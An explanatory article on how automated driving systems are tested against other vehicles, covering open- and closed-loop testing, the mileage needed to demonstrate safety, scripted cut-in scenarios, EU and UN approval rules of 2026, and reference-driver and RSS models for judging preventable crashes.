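# Testing autonomous vehicles against other vehicles, and applying the methods to AI systems

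## What is tested, and why counting miles is not enough

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human watching the road. A car with an ADS shares the road with drivers who cut in, brake without warning, block lanes and misjudge gaps. Developers and regulators therefore test these cars among other vehicles and record what the cars do.

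In one common test, an autonomous car travels along a motorway at 25 metres per second (about 56 miles per hour). A second car, travelling at 20 metres per second, moves into its lane 20 metres ahead and then brakes. The testers record the cars' positions and speeds, and whether the cars touch. The first car is the vehicle under test, which many papers call the ego vehicle. The second is a background vehicle, the term for every other vehicle in the test, whether a script, a simulation, a person or another ADS drives it. The starting positions, movements and goal together make up a scenario, which testers can run again with one thing changed, such as a gap of 15 metres or a wet road.

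Whether the wet road is a fair change depends on the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developers designed the ADS. A car whose ODD excludes snow should decline to drive in snow, which is a separate behavior to test.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) formalises the arrangement. It defines a test case as a tuple (q₀, s₀, …, sₙ), where q₀ is the starting state of the vehicle under test and s₀ to sₙ are the successive states of everything moving around it. The vehicle under test produces its own later states, q₁ to qₙ. A checker, called the oracle, then compares the completed run with each required property, such as "no collision", and returns pass or fail. The background vehicle's path is an input, fixed before the run. For the background vehicle to react to the vehicle under test, the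 testers have to supply a rule for its behaviour instead of a path.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what happens next. If it brakes half a second late when another car cuts in, the gap is smaller at the next step, and the software has to cope with the smaller gap. In an open-loop test, the software's output has no effect on what happens next. The testers give it a recording of a human driver who met a cut-in, ask for its planned path over the next few seconds, and score the plan, often by its distance from the path the human took. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such a test cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction between vehicles or recovery from a mistake. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), notes that open-loop scores often penalise valid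 alternatives, so a plan to change lanes around the other car may score worse than a plan that copies the human's braking.

Developers use open-loop tests anyway, because they are fast and repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving software tested both ways. Of seven systems, UniAD had the smallest error on the older measure, distance from the human path, but the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, still replays recorded traffic but scores plans on collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria. Its ranking of eight systems was close to the closed-loop ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score in replay and ranked third overall, but fell to fifth in closed loop because its caution led to penalties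 for driving slowly and running out of time. However, eight systems is a small sample, and the closed-loop tests were also run in a simulator, so the correlation doesn't show how well NAVSIM predicts performance on real roads.

### Crashworthiness and crash avoidance

The cut-in is a crash-avoidance test, which measures driving behaviour. The usual "crash test", in which a car with dummies in the seats hits a barrier, is a crashworthiness test. It measures how well the car protects people in a crash.

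Rating organisations run both crash-protection and crash-avoidance tests and score them separately. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of the European consumer-rating programme, gives 100 points to each. Crash Protection includes 40 points for frontal impacts and 35 for side impacts, while Crash Avoidance includes 60 for frontal collisions with cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. For five stars in 2026, a car needs 80% in the protection stage and 70% in the avoidance stage, and it can shift at most five surplus points between neighbouring stages. The avoidance tests assess warnings and automatic interventions in cars that people drive, so a good score does not certify an ADS.

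In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) issued its first crash-test ratings in 1995. About half of the vehicles were rated marginal or poor in the original frontal test. Virtually all have earned good ratings in that test since the 2013 model year, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. The institute did not add crash avoidance until 2013. People who cite crash-testing as a model for other technologies, including AI, are usually thinking of crashworthiness tests, where an outsider publishes a hard test and manufacturers design their vehicles to do well on it.

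An autonomous car, however, has to make decisions in response to moving vehicles, which a crumple zone hitting a fixed barrier does not. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock contrast the autonomous car with a curtain airbag. A laboratory can measure the airbag's inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures and impact configurations, because the airbag is fairly simple and engineers can define and recreate the conditions it will meet. Nobody can define and recreate everything other drivers might do.

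### Simulation, test track and public road

| Setting | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Low per run, after the cost of building the simulator | Limited by its models of sensors, vehicle physics and other drivers | High in principle, though runs can differ | None |
| Test track | High per run: vehicles, staff, equipment | Real car and real physics, staged traffic | Good, within the precision of the equipment | Small, if the testers control it well |
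| Public road | Very high for rare events, which take long distances to meet | Complete | Almost none | Falls on people who never agreed to the test |

Testers also have the most control over the traffic in simulation and the least on public roads, as Li and colleagues describe. A simulator can stage the cut-in at every gap from 2 to 50 metres, and a track crew can stage some of those gaps. On public roads, testers have to wait for another driver to cut in.

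Tests are less repeatable than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues report that closed-loop simulation takes hours per system and that scores vary considerably between runs. The driving software can cause some of this variation. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a planner that generates candidate paths at random and picks the best. Engineers can sometimes control the random numbers when they test the planner alone, but on a complete vehicle, small differences in starting conditions can make it practically impossible to reproduce a test exactly. One clean pass through the cut-in is therefore only one sample of the possible outcomes.

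A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). They must also ensure that their test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

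### How many miles would be enough

Only public roads are fully realistic, but measuring safety by counting crashes there takes a great many miles, because human drivers rarely kill anyone per mile driven. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013. Kalra and Paddock took the resulting rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark and asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe.

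Call the fatality rate per mile F. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is about −F when F is tiny. If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015, though its successor, Waymo, has since driven a distance of the same order of magnitude as the target.

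Koopman and Wagner did the same calculation for New York's taxis. The 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, 401 million miles, without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Koopman and Wagner call even these distances optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test driving is representative and that faults are random and independent. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, so their faults may not be independent.

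The 275-million-mile figure also applies only if nobody dies. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and a fleet twice as safe would average 1.5. The safer fleet would therefore have only a 22% chance of finishing with no deaths, and would fail the test about four times in five. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula for a record with some failures. For one fatal crash with one death, the required distance m, in multiples of 1/F, solves e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74, or about 435 million miles. A second such crash raises the distance to roughly 578 million.

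Software changes are the harder problem, because the calculation assumes that the same software drives every mile, and developers keep updating theirs. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero. A developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that the new version differs only slightly from the old one, but needs evidence other than the old miles to show it. A larger fleet would shorten the test, with 5,000 cars on the same schedule needing three months, but it would also expose the public to 5,000 unproven cars.

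Roads and human drivers change too. The US death rate was 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the road-safety regulator NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Demonstrating the first rate would take 217 million miles without a death, and the second 272 million. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, though the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year. The rate varies more between states than between these years. NHTSA puts Massachusetts at 0.57 for 2025 and New Mexico at 1.59, which would take 526 million and 188 million miles to demonstrate. The national rate is therefore the wrong benchmark for an ADS whose ODD is a single city.

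All of this concerns only the claim "no worse than human drivers". To show that an ADS is better, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ the true rate of the ADS. The two constants set 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For an ADS that is 20% safer, the answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. For one that is 5% safer it is 215 billion, because the gap H − λ enters as a square. Commoner events need much less driving. To match the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million without a crash. Counting miles can therefore settle something about minor crashes fairly early, and very little about deaths before a large fleet is already on the road.

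### Three uses for a chosen scenario

Nearly all of those millions of miles are uneventful, so testers learn more about how a car handles a close cut-in by staging one. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates the field's turn towards scenario-based testing to 2017 and attributes it to Kalra and Paddock's result. Testers can stage cut-ins to find faults, to estimate a crash rate, or to pass or fail a vehicle, and each purpose calls for a different choice of cut-ins.

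An engineer looking for faults wants cut-ins that make the car fail, even if they are very rare. Koopman and Wagner argue that some tests should try to disprove the belief that the system works. In their experience, feeding deliberately corrupted data into a vehicle's software often exposed defects that extensive field testing had missed.

Such a search does not give the crash rate on real roads. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 staged cut-ins end in a collision. That 3% depends on which cut-ins the engineer chose to stage. Cut-ins of that kind would contribute 3 crashes per 100 million miles if they happened once every million miles on real roads, but only 0.03 if they happened once every 100 million miles. To estimate the crash rate, engineers have to multiply each scenario's crash probability by its real frequency and add up the products. Importance sampling is the standard way to do this with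 few runs.

A pass-or-fail test must use the same scenario for every manufacturer, and a competent car must be able to pass it. To lose a closing speed v within a distance d, a car must decelerate at v²/2d. In the cut-in at the start, with a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres, the car needs only gentle braking of 0.6 metres per second squared, as long as the vehicle cutting in holds its speed. If the gap is 3 metres and the car takes half a second to respond, only half a metre remains, and the car would need to brake at 25 metres per second squared, well over twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a competent car fails such a test, and argue that many published methods for generating critical scenarios produce false rejections. They call the opposite error, when a test demands too little, a false acceptance. For example,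 a car that meets a green light and can drive through without changing speed will pass whether it drives carefully or recklessly.

A car that copes with a 10-metre cut-in may still fail at 15 metres, even though the longer gap should be easier. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems for this kind of consistency, and for whether a car that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties, so passing a hard test does not remove the need to test easier versions of it.

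## Scripted traffic scenarios on tracks and in regulations

To stage the same cut-in for two cars, or in two countries, testers have to write it down precisely. They start with a sentence, such as "a car in the next lane moves in ahead and then brakes", which engineers call a functional scenario. Next they list the quantities that can vary and give each one a range, which makes a logical scenario. Once they pick one value from every range they have a concrete scenario, which a simulator or a track crew can run. For the motorway cut-in described earlier, the last two stages might look like this:

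| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | One run (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle under test | 15 to 35 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the background vehicle | 10 to 30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap when it enters the lane | 2 to 50 m | 20 m |
| Its sideways speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Delay before it brakes | 0 to 3 s | 1 s |
| How hard it brakes | 1 to 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Road friction coefficient | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
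| Light | Night to full sun | Overcast day |

The choice of values can decide the result. Suppose the vehicle under test holds its speed until the background vehicle brakes, and starts braking a quarter of a second later. With the values in the right-hand column, it has to slow at about 5.3 m/s² to avoid a crash. If the background vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the vehicle under test has to slow at 7.4 m/s², which most cars can manage only on a dry road. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it can slow at only about 4.9 m/s², so it crashes in both cases.

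To run the scenario in software, engineers write it as a machine-readable file, commonly in OpenSCENARIO, a format maintained by the standards body ASAM. The file places the vehicles on a road, which a separate map file describes, and lists events that each pair an action with a trigger. In the cut-in, the first event moves the background vehicle across one lane when it is 20 metres ahead of the vehicle under test, and the second makes it brake one second later. The file gives the vehicle under test only a starting state and a destination, because the ADS does the driving. A newer version of the format, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets engineers specify ranges and constraints and have software choose the values.

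### Soft targets and triggers

On a track, the background vehicle is usually a soft target made of foam panels in the shape of a car, mounted on a flat robot platform low enough for a real car to drive over. The platform locates itself by satellite to within a few centimetres and receives the position of the vehicle under test by radio. It can then adjust its speed so that the lane change begins at the right gap.

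*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rulebook for approving fully automated vehicles, allows such targets if they look like real road users to the vehicle's sensors. In some tests, it calls for motorcycle targets only if safe, standardised ones exist. Testers may also alter the ADS to make a test possible, such as by changing its map data, but they must document the change and show that it does not affect the result.

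The crew records the position, speed and acceleration of both vehicles. From these they calculate the smallest gap, the hardest braking, the time to collision and, if the vehicles touch, the impact speed. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example, it is 20 metres divided by 5 metres per second, or 4 seconds, at the moment of the cut-in.

A scripted background vehicle follows its path whatever the vehicle under test does. If the vehicle under test is alongside when a timed trigger fires, the scripted vehicle steers into it, whereas most human drivers would have looked and waited. Unless someone checks the recording, the collision counts as a failure of the vehicle under test.

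An ADS that slows down early causes a different problem. Suppose it notices the background vehicle drifting towards the lane line and slows from 25 to 20 metres per second. Both vehicles now travel at the same speed, so the gap stops shrinking, and a trigger set for 20 metres may never fire. A timed trigger will fire, but perhaps with a gap of 35 metres and nothing to avoid. In either case the testers learn nothing about the car's emergency braking, even though it has driven well.

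Testers could let the platform drop back until the gap is right, but then a more careful car faces more aggressive traffic. They could discard runs in which the gap or speed misses its tolerance, but those will often be the runs in which the car was careful. The European Commission requires an ADS to anticipate vehicles that cut in, so a car that meets this requirement will tend to spoil the test of its emergency response.

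### A hundred million versions of one cut-in

Eight parameters with ten values each give 100 million concrete scenarios. At a minute per run, one simulator would need 190 years to run them all. A thousand simulators would finish in ten weeks, but strictly speaking, they would have to repeat the runs after every software update. A track crew doing six runs an hour would need about 1,900 years.

Combinatorial coverage is one way to reduce the number of runs. In a pairwise set, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Two parameters with ten values each have 100 pairs, so the set needs at least 100 runs, and software can usually build one with fewer than 200. A pairwise set works well for finding a fault that needs only two particular settings, such as a camera that loses the lane line on a wet road at night. But whether a car can stop in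 time depends on both speeds, the gap, the delay, the braking and the friction together. Each run contains 56 of the 56,000 possible combinations of three values, so 200 runs cover at most a fifth of them.

Testers can also sample scenarios at random. If a fraction p of the scenarios ends in a crash, the chance that n random runs include no crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for miles without a death. With a thousand runs, testers have a 95% chance of finding a weakness that causes crashes in 0.3% of the scenarios. They have only a 1% chance of finding one that causes crashes in 0.001%, or 1,000 of the 100 million scenarios.

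Even the full set leaves some gaps untested, because the ten gaps run from 2 to 50 metres in steps of more than 5 metres. A car with the inconsistencies that Li and colleagues found could pass at 13 and 18 metres but fail at 15.

Under the EU regulation, the approval authority chooses which combinations of variables such as speed, target and lane curvature to test. Its choice has to give "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation does not define how many runs are enough. The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under control in untested conditions.

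### The scenarios in European and UN rules

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems on motorways, which let the driver look away but require them to take over on request. It sets out three traffic scenarios. In a cut-in, a vehicle moves into the gap ahead of the automated car. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. In the third, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The regulation requires the automated car to avoid the crashes that a competent and careful human driver could avoid.

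EU Regulation 2022/1426 includes the same three for vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area or along a fixed route. For a cut-in, the European Commission requires the vehicle to avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the hardest braking the rule assumes, ρ the time the ADS takes to start braking and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the time equivalent of the braking distance v²/2β. The last is half of τ because braking is on average half as strong while it builds up. For most vehicles β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds.

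At the example's closing speed of 5 metres per second, the threshold is 0.67 seconds, or a gap of 3.3 metres. A car therefore fails if it hits a vehicle that cuts in 4 metres ahead, but may not fail if the vehicle cuts in 3 metres ahead. Regulation 157 uses a similar formula but allows a tenth of a second more, which raises the threshold gap to 3.8 metres. For a bus with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked as hard as a car, the EU formula assumes braking at 2.4 metres per second squared, which gives a threshold gap of 6 metres.

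These thresholds apply only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. They apply in all weather, though on ice no car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. An ADS approved for icy roads would have to drive more slowly to compensate.

Neither the cut-in formula nor the rule on braking lead vehicles covers the case in the table above where a car cuts in and then brakes. The formula uses the closing speed at the moment of the cut-in, so it doesn't account for later braking. The braking rule requires the vehicle to avoid a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, but only if no other vehicle has cut in. But the list of physical tests includes cut-ins by vehicles that are slowing down, so the authority has to decide for itself what counts as a pass.

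In other tests, the vehicle travels at up to 60 km/h and has to avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at 5 km/h, or a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. When it turns across traffic that has right of way, it has to leave enough time for the other driver to react within 1.5 seconds and brake gently.

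In one test, a harmless object such as a manhole lid or a small branch lies in the lane, and the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. Without this test, an overcautious ADS could pass all the others by braking for everything, then cause rear-end crashes on the road.

Euro NCAP uses soft targets and similar scenarios to rate how well human-driven cars avoid crashes. In one long-standing test, the car follows a target 12 or 40 metres ahead, both travelling at 50 km/h, and the target brakes at 2 or 6 metres per second squared. At 12 metres and the harder braking, a car that can brake equally hard must start braking within 0.86 seconds to avoid hitting the target. Euro NCAP awards points for performance in these tests, so manufacturers have a reason to do better than the legal minimum.

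The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added parking tests to the EU's rules in March 2026. The tests are for automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space by itself at no more than 30 km/h, and are a step towards letting manufacturers sell such cars without the usual limit of 1,500 a year per type. Testers put an object at specified places along the route, including just after the top of a ramp and behind a curve. They also cover a sensor while the car is moving, cut its wireless connection and drive another car across its path. The formula for cut-ins does not apply, because at parking speed the car has to avoid every collision in its direction of travel.

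The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the parking tests, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object". The European Commission defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Several of the tests therefore use an obstacle that the manufacturer has already said its car can detect.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Scripted tests cannot show that an ADS meets a target for deaths. Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative figure for market introduction of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to run for about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night. A manufacturer has to argue for such a figure from several kinds of evidence, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system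 is acceptably safe for a stated use.

In a safety case, a manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car handles every foreseeable cut-in within its ODD. It would use traffic recordings to justify the range of cut-ins covered, simulations to support the claim that the car handles them, and track tests to check the simulator's accuracy. If the track results then differed from the simulated ones, the manufacturer could no longer rely on the simulations.

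The rules that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 make the safety case central. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and dealing with hazards), and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, also notes that they set no single performance threshold.

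Tests still have two roles. First, manufacturers use their own tests as evidence in the safety case. If they use a simulator, the EU regulation requires them to establish that it is credible. They must compare its results with physical tests, describe the conditions for which it is valid and keep every version they used for certification. Second, the authority must conduct or witness a list of physical tests, which simulation cannot replace.

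The assessor also runs confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor chooses them by considering the purpose of the ADS, its ODD, and the scenarios and claims in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, so an assessor could check that a car whose ODD excludes snow won't drive itself in snow. They can also be virtual, if the simulator can represent the scenario.

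The text does describe traffic behaviour in some detail. An annex lists what animals may do as specifically as it does for pedestrians and cyclists, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May that the definition of "other road user" include animals, some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The group put off the question until after the vote.

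Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month after the vote, and ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for transport technology, gave late July 2026. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that an official of the UN working party expected January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) supports the January date. The notice, dated 30 July 2026, began a six-month period in which countries can object to UN Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

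That date applies to only one of two parallel sets of rules. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. The forum added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement as a Global Technical Regulation. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), its members are expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that cannot adopt it has to give the forum its reasons in writing.

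### The United States and China

The United States voted for the global regulation, but US law makes the regulation hard to copy. A federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Its test procedures must also be objective and let a manufacturer make sure that its vehicle complies, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need a test they can run before sale. A requirement to stop without contact from 25 metres per second when a target cuts in 20 metres ahead meets these conditions, but a requirement to present a convincing safety case probably does not, since two competent readers could disagree about whether the case is convincing.

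NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADSs on 10 March 2026 and expects them to lead to one or more federal standards. It has withdrawn its January 2025 proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes. An ADS does not currently have to pass a federal driving test before sale.

The agency relies on crash reports instead. Between June and December 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA says that following up with companies about such reports had led to seven recalls by July 2026 and helped it open seven formal investigations. Crash reporting is a form of in-service monitoring, and it finds faults only after cars with those faults are on the road.

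According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation China is writing builds on the global draft and adds further provisions. China does not belong to the 1958 agreement, so approval under Regulation 185 will not by itself let a manufacturer sell a car there.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

A fixed test gives every manufacturer the same task, and a rival or a consumer group can repeat it. The result is also hard to dispute. A manufacturer can often defend a doubtful assumption in a long safety case, but it cannot deny that its car hit the foam target.

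But manufacturers know a published test in advance. A developer can read in the EU regulation that the car's duty to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in at 5 metres per second begins at a gap of 3.3 metres, and tune the car for that case, as some carmakers tuned car bodies for published crash tests. An authority can make this harder by choosing the speeds and gaps itself, as the EU regulation requires, but the developer still knows that a foam car will cut in.

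A fixed list also suits some vehicles better than others. A parking system and a driverless lorry meet few of the same hazards, which is why the EU needed a separate annex for parking. Lists are also slow to change, and the UN rules took about ten years to negotiate. Manufacturers can revise a safety case with each software update and extend it to hazards that no regulator thought of. But they also choose the evidence in it, and they want the approval. If a manufacturer wrongly assumes that cut-ins at under 5 metres are too rare to matter, nobody will notice unless the assessor questions the assumption.

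Safety cases may therefore be most useful for helping assessors choose what to test. If a manufacturer claims that its car copes with every cut-in above 5 metres, the assessor can try one at 5.5 metres, in the rain, with a motorcycle. The manufacturer cannot prepare for only that trial, and a failure would undermine the whole claim instead of losing the car a few points. The EU regulation combines tests of this kind with a compulsory minimum list, which seems safer than relying on either alone, because the list still protects the public when the assessor is inexperienced or short of time.

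Regulation 185 depends more heavily on the assessor, and under mutual recognition, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. In January, Switzerland asked whether a requirement on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive a car approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom's representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. The UN working party is drafting guidance to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after the first manufacturers can apply.

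## The reference driver used to decide pass or fail

Some crashes, such as those after the 3-metre cut-in described earlier, happen however well the driver reacts. So before testers conclude from a collision that the ADS drove badly, they have to decide whether a good driver could have avoided it.

Testers decide whether an automated driving system (ADS) passes or fails by comparing it with a reference driver model, which is a formula or simulation of a careful human driver. They run the model and the ADS through the same scenario. If the model avoids the crash and the ADS does not, the ADS fails. If the model crashes too, the testers class the crash as unpreventable and do not fail the ADS for it. Engineers who search for dangerous scenarios use similar models to discard unavoidable crashes.

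### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) includes two models of a reference driver in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), its rules for automated lane keeping on motorways. Under the regulation, an automated car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver would avoid it. The two models are guidance for deciding which collisions are preventable, and they matter most where the regulation has no formula of its own, such as when a car cuts in and then brakes.

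The simpler one, the careful-driver model, uses four steps to handle a cut-in. The original version of the rules, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), gives the source of each number.

| Step | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the other car has drifted from the centre of its lane | Drift of more than 0.375 m | Japanese research |
| Judge the risk | 0.4 s | Japanese driving-simulator data |
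| React, until the brakes begin to act | 0.75 s | "Common data in Japan" |
| Brake, building up to 0.774 g | 0.6 s to reach full braking | Experiments by NHTSA and Japan |

Drivers wander a little within their lanes, so the model ignores the first 0.375 metres of sideways movement. The car then takes 1.15 seconds to start slowing. The model brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and it never steers. Full braking is 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared), which needs a dry road. Once the other car is fully in front, the model can brake at 0.85 g, a figure UNECE took from its regulation on automatic emergency braking.

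UNECE describes the model as an attentive human driver with driver-assistance systems, so the ADS has to match a good driver in a modern car. Most of the model's numbers come from Japan, but the current rules don't show this because UNECE left their origins out of the 2023 text.

### Where the pass line falls

Suppose that the vehicle under test is travelling at 100 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 70 km/h. The closing speed v is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. If t is the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the gap the model needs when it notices the cut-in is

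vt + v² / 2a = 8.33 × 1.15 + 8.33² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 9.6 + 4.6 = 14.2 metres

This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. If braking builds up steadily over 0.6 seconds, the car closes another 4.5 metres during the build-up, and its closing speed falls by 2.3 metres per second. It then needs 2.4 metres to lose the rest, for a total of 16.5 metres. A crash therefore counts as preventable only if the other vehicle cut in more than 16.5 metres ahead.

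Small changes to the assumptions move this line by several metres:

| Assumed driver and road | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 1.15 s delay, full braking at once | 14.2 m |
| 1.15 s delay, braking builds up over 0.6 s | 16.5 m |
| The same with a 0.75 s delay | 13.2 m |
| The same with a 1.5 s delay | 19.5 m |
| 1.15 s delay on a wet road (friction coefficient 0.5) | 19.1 m |

An ADS that hits a car cutting in 15 metres ahead passes if the reference driver takes 1.15 seconds to react, but fails if the reference driver takes 0.75 seconds. Each tenth of a second changes the cut-in distance that separates a pass from a fail by 0.8 metres in this case, and by 1.7 metres if the other car is travelling at 40 km/h.

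Regulation 157 also has the fixed cut-in formula described earlier, which gives a threshold of 8.7 metres at this closing speed. Testers measure that gap when the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane line. For a car of ordinary width moving sideways at 1 metre per second, this is about 0.7 seconds after the model driver notices it. By then a gap of 16.5 metres has shrunk to roughly 10, so the formula is slightly stricter than the model driver in this case. UNECE accepts the difference and expects automated cars to prevent some crashes that a human could not.

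### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A crash can be preventable without being the ADS's fault. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for deciding fault, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It begins with the distance that a car should keep from the one ahead:

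d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After responding, it brakes at b or harder, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, if it accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only b. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. For the cut-in above, the minimum distance is 66 metres, given a response time of 0.75 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 6 for the rear car and 7 for the front car. That is four times the careful driver's 16.5 metres, because the earlier calculation assumed the front car would hold its speed, while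 RSS allows for it to brake to a stop.

RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only when both this distance and the distance along the road are too short. A driver is responsible for the danger if they close in on a car already in their lane, or if they move across when the distance along the road is already too short. In the example, any cut-in at less than 66 metres is the other driver's fault.

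Mobileye's engineers proved that cars do not collide if every driver follows the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and nobody brakes or accelerates beyond the assumed limits. But the rules class a lot of ordinary driving as unsafe. For example, when a slower car cuts in 40 metres ahead, the car behind needs to brake at only 0.9 metres per second squared to match its speed, yet under RSS the driver who cut in would be at fault if the cars collided.

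An ADS that crashed after that cut-in would not be to blame for creating the danger, but it would fail under Regulation 157 because the careful driver avoids the crash easily. RSS covers such cases with a separate rule that a driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so. Regulation 157 has nearly the same rule. Without such a rule, a developer could use the car's lack of blame to excuse its making no attempt to cope with other people's mistakes.

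### Assumptions about other road users

The minimum distance given by the RSS formula depends heavily on how hard the developer assumes the car in front can brake. If the assumed maximum is 4 metres per second squared instead of 7, the minimum distance in the example falls from 66 metres to 46. Real drivers can brake much harder than that in an emergency, so the shorter distance would not be safe.

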